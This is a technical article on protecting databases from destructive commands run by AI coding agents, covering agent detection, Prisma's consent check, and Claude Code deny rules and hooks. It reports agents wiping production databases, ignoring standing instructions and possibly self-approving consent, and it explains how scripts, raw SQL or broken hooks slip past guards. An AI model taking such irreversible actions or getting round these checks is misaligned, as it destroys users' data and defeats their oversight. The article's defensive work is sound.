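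Harnesses use both names. OpenCode sets `AGENT=1`. Claude Code and the Copilot agent in Microsoft's editor VS Code set `AI_AGENT`, according to `is-ai-agent`, but neither follows Vercel's format. Claude Code's value looks like `claude-code_2-1-201_agent`, so a tool that checks for the exact text `claude-code` won't recognize it. A tool that only checks whether the variable has a value will still detect an agent.

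Neither name had become the standard by July 2026. At that time, the Go library *agent* (2026) read both but still described `AGENT` as a proposed convention. Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, lists both as standard variables in its registry of agents. Reading both is sensible for now, though `AGENT` is more likely to cause false alarms because the word also describes monitoring programs and build machines. *git-prism 0.9.1* limits this risk by accepting `AGENT` only when its value is `goose` or `amp`, the names of two coding agents.

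A common variable would help a tool recognize a new agent on the day of its release. It wouldn't help when the variable fails to reach the tool, or when it reaches a shell that a person is using.

### What tools do with the result

Most of the libraries' documentation is about output. A person may like colors, spinners and a pager that shows one screen at a time, while a model works better with plain text or structured data. The `is-ai-agent` documentation suggests structured errors and more detailed error traces. Packagist's *laravel/agent-detector dependents* page describes `laravel/pao`, which depends on Laravel's detector, as "Agent-optimized output for PHP testing tools".

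Companies also use detection to measure how much of their traffic comes from agents. Turborepo reports the agent's name in its usage data. Prolific, which recruits participants for online studies, has a package, *agentenv* (2026), that lets its command-line tool put the agent's name in the User-Agent header of each request. A remote service can't read environment variables on the caller's machine, so it can identify the agent this way only if the tool sends the name. The agent at PocketOS deleted Railway's volume with `curl`, which doesn't send the agent's name unless the caller adds it.

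Detection has spread quickly. Packagist, the main PHP package directory, counted about 8.2 million installs of Laravel's detector in July 2026. By late November, Packagist's *laravel/agent-detector statistics* page showed 33.5 million, including about 10 million from the previous 30 days. Automated builds inflate these figures, and many projects install the detector only because another package requires it.

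Of the common uses of agent detection, only skipping prompts directly affects destructive operations. *detect-coding-agent*, another Rust library, suggests that a tool running under an agent "Skip interactive prompts and use sensible defaults instead." This is harmless when the prompt asks which template to use for a new project, but a prompt about dropping a database has to default to "no". If a developer applies the advice to every prompt and the default is to continue, the tool skips confirmation when the caller is more likely to have mistaken the target.

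### Why agenthint calls detection advisory

*agenthint*, a detection library for JavaScript, Rust and Python, has the clearest warning about its limits. Its documentation says to treat the result as a hint, "never as a security boundary", and to use it for decisions about user experience, not for authentication, authorization, sandboxing or policy enforcement.

Before RDS deletes a database, it checks the caller's permission using credentials that Amazon issued and a policy that Amazon stores. But an environment variable comes from the caller's side, and the command-line tool has no independent record to compare it with. The variable also describes how a process started, not what its user has permission to do.

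Correctly detecting whether an agent is running a command also doesn't show whether the operation is authorized. A developer may have told an agent to reset a scratch database, so the deletion is intended even though the tool detects an agent. Data can also be lost when the tool correctly finds no agent, for example if a developer copies a mistaken reset command from a chat window into their own terminal.

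`agenthint` returns a confidence between 0 and 1 along with the signals it found. In its example, two Codex variables produce 0.92. The documentation includes no test data for these numbers, so 0.92 doesn't necessarily mean the tool is right 92% of the time. The scores are still useful for ranking signals, which a plain yes or no wouldn't allow.

### Agents that detection misses

The most predictable errors involve new agents, because the list of known agents comes with the installed version of the library, and many projects leave their dependencies unchanged for months. A project that stayed on Laravel's April release would not have recognized Goose, Cline or Junie from their own variables. A company's in-house agent is not on any public list, so tools will miss it unless its developers set a general variable.

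The marker can also fail to reach the tool. Docker starts a container with the variables from its image and those that the caller passes explicitly, so `CLAUDECODE` on a laptop doesn't automatically reach a migration tool inside a container. Many web projects run their database tools in containers. SSH also forwards few variables by default, so the marker usually doesn't reach tools that an agent runs on a remote server.

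Programs that were already running cause a less obvious version of this problem. A queue worker is a process that waits for jobs and runs them in the background. If a developer starts the worker and an agent later gives it a job, the worker still has the developer's environment. The documentation for the package *impruthvi / agent-detector-laravel* warns that the package's result in such processes reflects the environment at startup. It says this is rarely an issue because agents set their variables before the process starts, but that doesn't cover a worker that someone else started.

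`git-prism` deliberately reports no agent whenever `CI` has a value, even if it also finds an agent's marker. GitHub's cloud version of Copilot runs on GitHub Actions, a build service that sets `CI`, so `git-prism` will miss it. The rule makes sense for keeping automated builds out of statistics about agents, but a guard that used it would miss an agent running unattended.

When a tool uses detection only to control formatting, an agent it fails to detect receives colored text and progress bars, which are harder to parse. The agent may also get a prompt it can't answer, causing the command to hang or fail. The agent or its user can usually fix this by rerunning the command with different flags.

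If a tool that uses detection to guard deletions fails to detect an agent, it treats the agent like a person and runs only the ordinary guard. If that guard is a prompt that `--force` skips, the agent can wipe the wrong database without the extra check its user was counting on.

### People whom detection mistakes for agents

Replit sets `REPL_ID` in every workspace, including those where a person types all the commands, so `agenthint` gives this signal low confidence. Laravel's detector and `is-ai-agent` both treat the variable as a sign of Replit's agent without any further condition, so they also classify a person running commands on Replit as an agent.

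Hugging Face's registry similarly identifies Warp by the variable that names the terminal program and Zed by a variable set in the editor's terminal, although people also use both for ordinary work. For Warp, `is-ai-agent` checks for a run identifier instead. For Zed, Laravel's detector also requires particular pager settings, which narrows the match, but Zed's developers or users might change those settings.

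Configuration can have the same effect. Several libraries treat `COPILOT_GITHUB_TOKEN` and `COPILOT_MODEL` as signs of GitHub Copilot, though their names suggest that they hold a credential and a model choice. If a developer sets either one in a shell startup file, it will be set in every terminal, whether or not Copilot is running.

A marker that an agent did set can also remain after a person takes over. Claude Code sets `CLAUDECODE` in sessions of tmux, a program that keeps terminals open in the background. If a person later connects to one of those sessions and runs a tool, the tool finds the agent's marker. According to its release notes, Anthropic fixed a related bug in which Claude Code failed to save transcripts of sessions that people had started from VS Code's terminal or from any shell that had inherited Claude Code's variables. The bug shows that these markers reach shells where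 people work and can affect more than formatting.

If a tool mistakes a person for an agent when formatting its output, the person gets plain or structured text and may wonder why the colors are missing. The effect of the same mistake on a deletion depends on how the tool treats agents.

| Error | Agents get different output | Agents face an extra check before deletion | Agents skip the confirmation prompt |
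|---|---|---|---|
| The tool misses an agent | The agent has to parse text meant for people | The agent faces only the ordinary guard and may destroy data | The agent meets a prompt, and the command may hang or fail |
| The tool mistakes a person for an agent | The person gets text meant for a program | The tool blocks or delays an intended deletion | The person can destroy data without any warning |

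An extra check that wrongly stops a person doesn't destroy anything, but it can weaken the guard later. Someone who resets a test database on Replit several times a day will look for an override. If the override is an environment variable, the quickest solution is to set it in the shell startup file. Every process started from that shell, including the next agent, then inherits it.

A tool that detects agents should therefore use detection only to add checks on destructive operations, and should keep a guard that works without it. The Rails marker, for example, stops `db:drop` on a production database even if the tool has misidentified the caller.

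## Prisma's consent check and the removal of its reset command

Prisma is one of the few tools that use caller detection to guard a destructive operation. Since version 6.15, released on 27 August 2025, its command-line tool has refused to run `prisma migrate reset --force` for an AI agent it recognizes. The agent is supposed to ask the user for permission, then repeat the command with an environment variable that stands for the user's consent. Prisma 8 has no reset command. It asks every caller, person or agent, to approve individual changes that would lose data.

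### When Prisma suggested the reset itself

Prisma's `migrate dev` command, which creates and applies migrations during development, checks whether the database still matches the project's earlier migrations. A mismatch, which Prisma calls drift, often arises because someone changed the database directly. Before version 6.5, Prisma responded to drift by offering to wipe the database and start again. Madden quotes the prompt as "We need to reset the database… All data will be lost." A developer who only wanted to add a field could delete all the data by typing `y`.

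In March 2025, Prisma stopped offering to reset databases in version 6.5, announcing the change under the heading "Databases can only be reset manually and explicitly". Users now had to run the reset command themselves. But Prisma still suggested resetting. According to Madden, errors in past versions ended with "You may use `prisma migrate reset`".

In *URGENT*, a plea for help on Prisma's community forum, Bila (2025) describes running `migrate dev` and getting warnings about drift. Prisma suggested a reset and warned that all data would be lost. Bila went ahead on 29 June 2025, on what turned out to be the production database, and lost more than 180 research protocols that had no local backup.

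Sundarani (2026), in *What to Put in Your AGENTS.md So Your Agent Handles the Database*, a post on Prisma's blog, writes that more than one developer has watched an agent decide that a reset was the cleanest fix for a migration conflict. This is anecdotal, but it fits the information agents are given, because Prisma recommended the command in its own error messages for years.

### How the consent check works

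Suppose Claude Code is adding a field to an application and runs into drift. It decides to start over and runs `prisma migrate reset --force`, perhaps because an earlier error suggested the flag. From version 6.15, the following happens:

1. Prisma looks for signs that a known agent started it and recognizes Claude Code.
2. It stops before touching the database and returns an error that begins "Prisma Migrate detected that it was invoked by", followed by the agent's name.
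3. The rest of the error addresses the agent. It says to stop, explain the planned action to the user and explain why nobody can reverse it.
4. The agent asks the user for consent. According to Prisma's reference page for the command, it should also establish whether this is a development or a production database.
5. If the user agrees, the agent sets the variable `PRISMA_USER_CONSENT_FOR_DANGEROUS_AI_ACTION` and runs the command again. Prisma then wipes the database.

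Prisma's consent check returns an error and leaves the agent to ask the user for confirmation. Prisma (2025) announced in its changelog that the tool would "prompt for explicit confirmation", but the tool doesn't display a yes-or-no prompt itself. An agent usually runs commands without a terminal, so it couldn't show the user a prompt from Prisma anyway.

Burk (2025), in *ORM 6.15.0, AI Safety Guardrails for Destructive Commands & More*, calls Prisma the first ORM with this level of protection. An object-relational mapper (ORM) is a library that lets a program handle database rows as objects in its own language. The claim may be true of checks that treat agents differently from people. But Laravel, which also includes an ORM, has been able to block its reset commands for every caller since May 2024, even with `--force`.

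### What the variable proves about consent

The variable comes from the same process as the command, so Prisma can't verify that a person agreed to the reset. Prisma receives the same input whether the user read the explanation and approved the reset, the agent took "go ahead and fix the database" as permission, or the agent set the variable without asking.

Prisma's reference page names the variable but doesn't specify what it must contain. The required value would affect how easily someone could set the variable by accident, but no value would prove that the user consented. If any value is enough, an agent can write `1`. If Prisma requires the user's own words, the agent supplies those too, and Prisma has no copy of the conversation to check them against.

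Sundarani's post offers rules to paste into AGENTS.md, one of which tells the agent to show the user Prisma's message and "never self-approve it". The rule is needed because the check cannot verify consent. But it is a plain-language instruction, like Replit's code freeze, so an agent can break it.

Real verification would require something the agent can't produce. Railway's command-line tool, for example, asks for a one-time code before it deletes a project if the account has two-factor authentication. A similar code for database resets would stop an agent that hadn't asked the user, if the codes came from a separate device. It would also stop every unattended script that rebuilds a test database overnight, unless Prisma exempted callers it doesn't recognize as agents.

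The check can still prevent deletions. An agent that follows the latest error message would previously have added `--force`, but with the newer message it would ask the user instead. The agent also sees this instruction when it is about to delete the data, whereas a rule in a project file may be far back in its context. Neither Burk's announcement nor the reference page gives any test results, so it is unclear how often agents comply.

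Prisma's check treats a production database and a scratch copy alike, leaving the agent and the user to work out which one they have. If the agent has mistaken production for a scratch copy, it will probably describe it that way when it asks for consent, and a user who trusts that description will agree. A user who checks the address in the connection string is more likely to catch the mistake.

Frequent questions make that less likely. Sundarani recommends doing experimental work in temporary databases from Prisma's `create-db` tool, which delete themselves after 72 hours. Resetting one is harmless, but the check still interrupts the agent, which adds to prompt fatigue. Rails avoids most of these interruptions by reading the environment marker in the database first.

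The consent may also last longer than the user intended. As Prisma documents it, the variable doesn't name a database, so it could count as consent to later resets of other databases if an agent sets it in a shell that keeps variables between commands (Claude Code's does not) or a developer adds it to a shell startup file.

### Which commands and agents the check covers

Prisma's reference page mentions the check only for `migrate reset --force`. Madden writes that version 6.15 refuses "the most destructive commands" from detected agents, and Sundarani refers to "Prisma's own destructive commands", but neither names a second command. The obvious candidates are `db push --force-reset`, which wipes the database before updating its structure, and `db push --accept-data-loss`, which deletes data that no longer fits the updated structure. A team that relies on the check for these commands can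 test it by having its own agent run them on a temporary database.

The announcement lists Claude Code, Gemini CLI, Qwen Code, Cursor, Aider and Replit among the agents that Prisma detects. If Prisma doesn't recognize an agent, `--force` takes effect immediately, as it would for a script.

The check also covers only Prisma's command-line tool. Sundarani points out that an agent can still run `DROP TABLE` through an SQL client. It may not need a separate client, because Prisma's MCP server for its hosted databases lets an agent execute SQL. Sundarani advises giving agents disposable databases for risky work and keeping production credentials out of their reach, which protects the data whether or not Prisma detects the agent.

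### Shadow databases

Some Prisma commands erase data as a side effect of planning. Prisma versions before 8 store a project's history as a folder of SQL migrations. To work out the database structure those migrations produce, they run them in a second, disposable database called the shadow database. They wipe this database without a prompt at the start of every run so that leftovers from the previous run don't affect the result.

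Prisma usually creates and deletes the shadow database automatically. Many hosted database services don't allow that, so the developer has to create an empty database and give Prisma its address. The mistake is easy to make with `migrate diff`, a command that works out the difference between two versions of a database's structure. bushmasterhtps, in *Production Postgres tables missing after Prisma shadow DB command*, a thread on Railway's forum, reports that a command of this form emptied a live database:

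```
prisma migrate diff \
  --from-migrations MIGRATIONS_FOLDER \
  --to-schema-datamodel SCHEMA_FILE \
  --shadow-database-url SHADOW_ADDRESS
```

The command asks which changes would bring the structure in the migrations folder into line with the project's current schema file. Prisma carries it out roughly like this:

1. It connects to the address given as the shadow database and deletes everything there.
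2. It runs all the migrations in the folder on the empty database.
3. It compares the resulting structure with the schema file.
4. It reports the difference.

In this case the shadow address came from `DATABASE_URL`, which pointed at production, so the first step deleted the live tables. Rerunning the migrations can recreate the tables but not their rows. `DATABASE_URL` is tempting to use because it is usually the only database address a project already has.

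A check for existing rows in the shadow database would work better here than a check for duplicate addresses. A shadow database should hold no data that anyone needs, so rows in a table of users would be a good reason to stop. Prisma's documentation warns developers not to use the same address for the main and shadow databases, but checking for this wouldn't be straightforward. The command compares a folder with a file, and the only database involved is the shadow one. Prisma would have to look up the main address in the project's settings, which on a developer's machine may well be for a different database.

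Other Railway customers lost data the same way. On 22 May 2026, yura250292 reported that a `migrate diff` pointed at production by accident had dropped the entire public schema, the part of a PostgreSQL database where tables go by default. azarapersi reported in *Production database dropped by shadow-database-url mistake* that they ran the same command on a healthy database with 66 applied migrations and then found no tables left. Railway's delayed deletion doesn't cover tables dropped with SQL, so it couldn't help these customers.

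### The Supabase wipe of 28 July 2026

An agent made this mistake on 28 July 2026, according to a developer's report summarized in the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1676*. Claude Opus 5, running in Claude Code, was working on its own to repair the database structure of the developer's personal project. The live database was on Supabase, a hosted PostgreSQL service. The agent ran `prisma migrate diff` with the production database set as the shadow database, and Prisma dropped all 22 tables. The developer later recovered or rebuilt most of the content.

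All of this rests on the developer's own account. The database lists three reports (a Reddit post and two write-ups on other sites), and one of the write-ups dates the wipe to early August. The July date is more likely, because Madden mentions what is almost certainly the same wipe in a post published on 30 July. In the Reddit post, the developer says that the agent wiped everything within ten minutes, and that older models had worked on the project without doing so. One bad session doesn't show that the newer model is more dangerous, since it may have been the first to need a shadow database.

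The developer had given the agent access to production, which made the mistake possible. But someone asked to approve the command could easily have agreed to it, because `migrate diff` sounds read-only and the deletion depends on the value of one option.

Prisma's consent check probably didn't apply to `migrate diff`. Claude Code was on the list of recognized agents from the start, so the check should have made Prisma refuse to run the command and tell the agent to ask for consent, but the account mentions no refusal. The developer might have been using a version older than 6.15, or the agent might have set the consent variable. The simplest explanation, though, is that Prisma attached the check to a command whose purpose is deletion, while `migrate diff` deletes data only as a step in doing something else.

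A wipe like this can also be hard to trace. Wisp's *How to Forensically Investigate a Database Wipe* describes how a company discovered that an AI coding agent had emptied its production PostgreSQL database. Users who logged back in got new accounts. The team found no mass deletion in the application's logs, no faulty script in recent releases and no stray job in the schedule. The key evidence was the transcript of the agent's session, so it is worth keeping such transcripts where the agent can't delete them.

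### Error messages that print an override

Madden's main example of an agent following an error message is the loss of 87 tables, which a user reported as issue 36183 in Claude Code's public bug tracker. By his account, the agent responded to a schema warning with increasingly drastic steps until the tables were gone, and he says nothing in the tool checked whether the project's settings pointed at production. Madden doesn't specify which command or flag the agent used, or whether the user recovered the data, so his explanation of the cause is somewhat uncertain.

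Madden blames errors that print an override such as `--force`, but leaving the override out can also cause problems. People need to know how to proceed when they do want the deletion, and scripts need a flag that works without a terminal. An agent that finds no override in the error can search the documentation or source code, or switch to `psql`, where Prisma has no guard. Madden prefers errors that offer a safe way to finish the task. For example, when Prisma 8 has no migration from the database's current version to the requested one, its error gives the commands to plan and run it.

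Where an error does print an override, the damage depends on how much the override permits.

| Guard | Override in the error message | What it permits |
|---|---|---|
| Prisma 7's reset prompt, without a terminal | `--force` | Wiping whichever database the connection string names |
| Prisma's warning about a lossy `db push` | `--accept-data-loss` | Any data loss the update causes |
| Prisma's consent check | The consent variable, after asking the user | Wiping whichever database the connection string names |
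| Rails' marker check | `DISABLE_DATABASE_ENVIRONMENT_CHECK=1` | Any guarded command on any database |
| Laravel's prohibited commands | None | Nothing |
| Prisma 8's `db update` | A flag such as `--delete Legacy` | Losing the data of the named item |

### Approving named changes in Prisma 8

In Prisma 8, the developer describes the tables, fields and indexes the application needs in a file called the contract. To change the database, the developer or agent edits the contract and has Prisma update the database to match. The command `db update` does this directly on a development database. It compares the live database with the contract and makes the necessary changes, but stops if any would destroy data.

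Suppose an agent removes an unused model called `Legacy` from the contract and runs `prisma db update` without a terminal. Applying the change would drop the table behind `Legacy`, so Prisma refuses with the error code `CLI.CONSENT_REQUIRED`. According to Prisma's *Error reference*, the error lists every question that still needs an answer and a flag for each possible answer, such as `--delete Legacy` or a `--rename` flag. The agent can then run:

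```
prisma db update --delete Legacy
```

Prisma's *db update* page says the flag permits the loss of data from one model, one field or one table that no model uses. Anything else that would lose data needs its own flag. An agent whose update would delete 87 tables would get a very long error and would normally have to name each table in its next command. One flag can also cover every model in a namespace (a named group of models) if the developer has removed the whole namespace from the contract.

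Offering a choice between deleting and renaming in the error is an improvement, because an agent that only meant to rename a model can keep the data. When someone renames a model, a tool that compares the old and new structures may treat the change as one table removed and another added. It then drops the old table and creates an empty one, much as Terraform destroys and recreates a resource when someone renames its block without adding a `moved` block.

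Prisma has tightened this design since its first release. The early-access documentation described a flag, `-y` or `--yes`, that confirmed prompts. In July 2026, Madden still described `-y` as accepting the destructive operations in the current plan, and defended it because it covered only those operations. But an agent could add `-y` without reading the plan. According to the current error reference, `--yes` doesn't grant consent, so the caller has to name what may be lost.

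The agent can still copy those names from the error message. The flags also name parts of the contract and don't identify the database. If the agent mistakes production for a scratch copy because of the connection string, `--delete Legacy` looks correct either way, and Prisma deletes the live data. The flag limits the loss to the `Legacy` table, but that loss could still be serious if the table held the customer records.

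Prisma 8 also reports an error, `CLI.CONSENT_UNUSED`, if a caller passes `--delete Legacy` and no question about `Legacy` comes up. The cause is usually a typo, but the agent could also be connected to a different database from the one it intended. Depending on the command, Prisma reports the error either before it acts or after a run that would otherwise have succeeded, so the error may come too late to prevent other changes.

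Some of Prisma 8's consent questions require a token, which the caller passes with `--confirm`. The error message includes the token, so an agent can copy it. If a question has neither a token nor a matching flag, the caller can answer it only in an interactive session. This is the strictest option, although a program can still attach a terminal and type the answer.

### Planning without a database, and the version marker

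Prisma 8 doesn't need a shadow database because it compares two versions of the contract instead of replaying SQL files. According to Prisma's setup instructions, the project file `migrations/app/refs/db.json` records which version the development database has. `migration plan` works out the steps from that version to the new one without connecting to anything. It therefore can't wipe a database, so this change would have prevented the Supabase wipe and the three Railway cases.

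Prisma 8 stores a marker in each database that records which contract version the database matches. Each migration specifies its starting version and the version it produces. If the marker doesn't match the starting version, Prisma rejects the migration before changing anything.

Madden says the marker stops mistakes such as a wrong `.env` file or a wrong connection string, but it does so only when the two databases are at different versions. Suppose development and production are both at version A, as they would be just after a release. A developer removes `Legacy` and plans a migration from A to B. The agent tries to run it on the development database, but `DATABASE_URL` points to production. Because production is also at version A, the marker matches and the migration runs.

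This situation is common because teams plan migrations from production's current version. The marker protects well against running migrations out of order or on another project's database. Unlike the Rails marker, which stores the environment's name, it doesn't distinguish production from development.

Prisma also runs checks before and after each step in a migration. If a step adds a `phone` column, Prisma first confirms that the column doesn't exist yet, then adds it and confirms that it's there. If the second check fails, Madden writes, Prisma aborts the migration without modifying the database. These checks catch steps that fail or have already run, but they wouldn't stop an unwanted `DROP TABLE`, which would pass both because the table exists beforehand and is gone afterwards.

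Prisma 8 relies on labels to guard against unwanted changes. It marks each step as `additive`, `widening`, `data` or `destructive`, and a team can write a rule for its automated builds that blocks destructive steps until someone reviews them. In a sample on Prisma's blog, adding a required `displayName` field produces two steps, and Prisma labels the one that makes the column required as destructive, although it deletes no rows. If routine changes carry the label, reviewers may start to ignore it. In the same sample, `migrate` applies both steps with no sign of a confirmation, so the label seems to inform reviewers rather than stop the command.

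### Raw connections and the planned Migration Runner

Madden's statement that Prisma 8 has no command to delete a database applies to the tool that manages tables. Prisma also sells hosted databases, which programs can delete through its Management API. Burk's 2025 post links to a ready-made build step that deletes them. An agent with the right credentials could delete a whole database this way without having to answer any of Prisma 8's questions about individual tables.

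An agent with a connection string can also skip Prisma and send SQL directly, which Madden concedes no tool can prevent. If someone changes the structure of a database outside Prisma, Prisma 8 commands such as `db verify` report that it no longer matches its recorded version. This helps a team notice dropped tables but doesn't restore them. A comparison of structures also wouldn't detect a plain `DELETE`, which leaves the structure unchanged.

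Prisma 8 can reject a `DELETE` statement that has no `WHERE` clause, the part that limits which rows are deleted. The developer has to configure this rule, and it applies only to queries that the application sends through Prisma. A `DELETE` statement with a `WHERE` clause that matches every row would presumably pass.

Madden's longer-term solution is to take the connection string away from the agent. In July 2026, he announced a Migration Runner for Prisma's hosted databases, which would run migrations on Prisma's side. An agent would request a migration through an API, and the Runner would back up the database before making the change. It could also test the migration on a copy of the production database first. This would move the guard from the client to the service. However, the agent would still hold a token for Prisma's API, and Madden doesn't say whether that token could be limited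 to migrations. At PocketOS, a token that its owner had created to manage domains could also delete the production volume.

Prisma 8's design is sound in several places, particularly the removal of the shadow database, but the evidence for its safety comes from the company that sells it. In the post, Madden reports no trials with agents and asks readers to report what their agents get wrong. The software is also still changing. Prisma's *Overview* calls it both a release candidate (a near-final test version) and the recommended version. Releasebot's *Prisma Release Notes* list the 23rd release candidate on 6 November 2026, with guidance on breaking changes. If a project stays on Prisma 7 because version 8 lacks a feature it needs, it keeps both the reset command and the shadow database.

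## Matching command names in agent harnesses, compared with guards at the effect

Developers who stay on Prisma 7 can add their own check in the agent harness to block the reset command before Prisma starts. Most such checks match command names. This works for any tool the agent can start, but the text of a command doesn't always show what it will do. For example, a project script called `bin/refresh` can reset a database.

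### How Claude Code matches a command

Claude Code runs shell commands through a tool called Bash, and users can write permission rules for that tool in a settings file. These two rules cover Prisma's migration commands:

```json
{
  "permissions": {
    "ask": ["Bash(npx prisma migrate *)"],
    "deny": ["Bash(npx prisma migrate reset *)"]
  }
}
```

`npx` is the usual way to start a JavaScript tool that belongs to a project, and the asterisk stands for any text. Suppose the agent proposes `cd web && timeout 60 npx prisma migrate reset --force`. According to Anthropic, Claude Code handles it as follows:

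1. It splits the line at `&&` and checks each part separately.
2. It removes `timeout 60`, because `timeout` is on a fixed list of wrappers, programs that only run another command.
3. It compares each part with the deny rules. The second part matches, so Claude Code blocks the whole line.
4. If no deny rule had matched, it would have tried the ask rules. `npx prisma migrate deploy` matches the one above, so Claude Code would ask the user.
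5. If no ask rule matches either, the allow rules and the session's permission mode decide.

Claude Code applies the first rule that matches in this order, even if a later rule is more specific. Adding an allow rule for the harmless `npx prisma migrate status` would not stop the prompt, because Claude Code checks the ask rules first.

In Manual mode, Claude Code asks the user about most commands that no rule covers. In auto mode, a second model called a classifier reviews them instead. Auto mode has been the default mode on every plan since version 2.1.283, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026).

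Small differences in wording can defeat a rule by accident. `npx` is not on the list of wrappers that Claude Code removes before matching, so a deny rule for `prisma migrate reset *` would miss `npx prisma migrate reset`, the form that most projects use. It would also miss commands that start with `docker exec`. A pattern with an asterisk at both ends, `*migrate reset*`, covers these forms but also blocks a Git commit whose message mentions the command. Anthropic writes that a rule covers the form Claude usually produces and "isn't a security boundary around the program".

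Allow rules carry a different risk. When a user approves `bin/refresh` and chooses not to be asked again, Claude Code saves a rule for the command's text. If a colleague later adds a database reset to the script, the rule still allows the command.

### Checking a command with a hook

Users who need more than patterns can write a hook, a program that Claude Code runs at a set point in its work. A `PreToolUse` hook runs before each tool call and receives the call as JSON, a structured text format. This one blocks two kinds of reset:

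```bash
#!/bin/bash
COMMAND=$(jq -r '.tool_input.command')
if echo "$COMMAND" | grep -qE 'prisma migrate reset|rails db:reset'; then
  echo "This command wipes a database. Ask the user first." >&2
  exit 2
fi
exit 0
```

The second line extracts the command and the third searches it. Exit code 2 blocks the call, and Claude Code passes the message to the model. Exit code 0 without output leaves the decision to the permission rules, so a hook that finds nothing wrong does not approve the command.

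A broken hook usually lets the command through. According to Anthropic's reference, this happens if the path to the script contains a typo, the script takes too long, or it exits with code 1, the usual code for failure on Unix systems. Since version 2.1.295, users can set `onFailure` to `"block"`, which makes Claude Code reject the command in all three cases. Testing a new hook on a disposable database is worthwhile, because an ordinary session gives little sign that the hook isn't working until the agent runs the command the hook was meant to block.

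### Published lists of dangerous commands

Many users install rules that someone else has written. cc-safe-setup, a collection of hooks for Claude Code, includes one called `block-database-wipe`, which takes a single command to install. It looks for these names:

- **Prisma:** `prisma migrate reset` and `prisma db push --force-reset`
- **Rails:** `rails db:drop` and `rails db:reset`
- **Laravel:** `php artisan migrate:fresh`
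- **Django and Sequelize:** the `flush` command and `sequelize db:drop`
- **SQL:** `DROP DATABASE`, `DROP TABLE` and `TRUNCATE TABLE`

The collection's page introduces the hook with a report that Claude loaded a production database's address from an `.env` file and ran tests that wiped the database. No test command is on the hook's list, so it might well have missed this incident, which is the kind of mistake the Rails marker was designed for. The page acknowledges that the loaded `.env` file was the root cause and advises users to fix both.

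Command lists also differ between guards for the same framework. HOL Guard's *Laravel command protection* sends `db:wipe`, `migrate:fresh`, `migrate:reset`, `migrate:refresh`, `migrate:rollback` and two commands that empty job queues to the user for review. It skips requests for help and, for the resets and rollbacks, dry runs. Laravel's own `prohibitDestructiveCommands` can disable only the first five, but its check runs inside each command, so it also works when a project script runs the command.

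Prempti is an experimental project that applies rules to an agent's tool calls. It comes from the developers of Falco, a security tool that monitors servers and containers. According to CNCF, the foundation that hosts Falco, Prempti allows a call, denies it or asks the user. A rule for Prisma, modeled on the foundation's sample, could look like this:

```yaml
- rule: Deny Prisma reset
  desc: Blocks commands that reset a Prisma database
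  condition: tool.name = "Bash" and tool.input_command contains "migrate reset"
  output: Falco blocked a database reset (%tool.input_command)
  priority: CRITICAL
  source: coding_agent
  tags: [coding_agent_deny]
```

Prempti lets a call go ahead if no deny or ask rule matches it, according to Falco's *Guardrails and Observability for AI Coding Agents*. It also has a monitor mode, which logs calls without blocking them. A team could run this mode for a week, notice that its agents call `bin/refresh`, and read the script to find out what it does.

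The main limit, which CNCF acknowledges, is that if an agent compiles a program and runs it, Prempti gets the text of both commands but no information about what the program does to the system.

### What a harness check does well

A harness check runs before any tool starts, so it can cover tools and commands that have no guard of their own. For example, an ask rule for any command containing `--shadow-database-url` would have stopped an agent for approval before it ran the `migrate diff` command that bushmasterhtps posted on Railway's forum. The person asked to approve the command would still have had to notice the wrong address.

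Users can also install these checks without waiting for a vendor or an administrator. On 24 January 2026, boxabirds (2026) published a hook for databases on D1, Cloudflare's hosted database service, explaining that a staging database had been deleted the day before. Changing D1 itself would have required Cloudflare's cooperation.

The harness doesn't need caller detection either, because every command it checks comes from its own agent. The rule doesn't apply to a developer who types the same reset in an ordinary terminal, whereas Prisma has to guess whether the caller is an agent.

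An agent can't bypass a deny rule by adding a flag to the command. Administrators can set deny rules centrally for an organization, and the University of Vermont describes these as absolute because users cannot allow the command again. Anthropic documents that Claude Code checks deny rules before it considers the permission mode, so a deny rule for `terraform destroy` would probably have stopped the agent at DataTalks.Club, even though Grigorev had turned off permission prompts.

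Written instructions don't provide that assurance. In July 2025, the Cursor user Per_Swede reported in *Agent decides (again) to wipe entire DB* that the agent had reset a whole database while trying to fix an error in saving one kind of record. It was the second such wipe, and the user's standing instructions forbade this kind of action. Other users recommended a database account that can't delete anything and a separate database for the agent.

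Instructions are often hard to turn into rules. In *When "Do Not" Is Not deny*, Yan (2026) collected security instructions from 481 public files that developers had written for Claude Code. Only about 4 to 16 percent had a matching built-in control, depending on how closely the control had to fit. These percentages cover only the instructions the method found, about two thirds of those eligible. "Never run npm publish" is easy to convert into a deny rule, but "Ask before deleting production data" is harder because the text of a reset command rarely shows which database is the production one.

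### Four routes to an empty database

Suppose a web application has a script called `bin/refresh`, which a developer wrote to clean up a laptop between tasks:

```bash
#!/bin/bash
bin/rails log:clear tmp:clear
bin/rails db:reset
```

A second version of the project uses Prisma 7, where the last line is `npx prisma migrate reset --force`. A user asks Claude Code to get rid of some stale test data. `DATABASE_URL` still points at production after a debugging session, and neither of them has noticed.

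The agent could empty the database by typing the reset command itself, running `bin/refresh`, or sending a `DROP TABLE` statement through `psql`, or it could delete the database through the hosting company's API. The table shows what each guard would do if it were the only one. The hook is `block-database-wipe`. The entries for deletion protection apply to a database on Amazon RDS, and those for delayed deletion apply to one on Railway.

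| Route | Database-wipe hook | Rails check | Prisma's consent check | RDS deletion protection | Railway's delayed deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reset command typed directly | Blocks it | Blocks it | Refuses and tells the agent to ask | No effect | No effect |
| `bin/refresh` | No match | Blocks it | Refuses and tells the agent to ask | No effect | No effect |
| `DROP TABLE` through `psql` | Blocks it | Not called | Not called | No effect | No effect |
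| Deletion through the hosting API | No match | Not called | Not called | Refuses | Restorable for 48 hours |

The reset command is the best-protected route. The hook matches its name, Rails finds the `production` marker in the database, and Prisma detects Claude Code. The reset doesn't trigger the guards in RDS or Railway, because it reaches those services only as SQL.

When the command is inside a script, the harness gets the text `bin/refresh`, which isn't on any list. The Rails check still works, since the script calls the same `db:reset` command and Rails reads the same marker. Prisma's check also works, because the script inherits the variable `CLAUDECODE`. That check might fail if the script ran Prisma inside a Docker container.

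**Raw SQL.** The hook is the only guard in the table that helps here, and it works only if the command includes the SQL statement. Developers often keep longer SQL in a file that `psql` reads, and then the command contains only the file's name. A database account without permission to drop tables would prevent the loss in both cases.

**The hosting API.** The hook has no entry for `aws rds delete-db-instance` or Railway's `volumeDelete`, though a user could add both. Unless they do, only the guards at RDS and Railway protect against these deletions.

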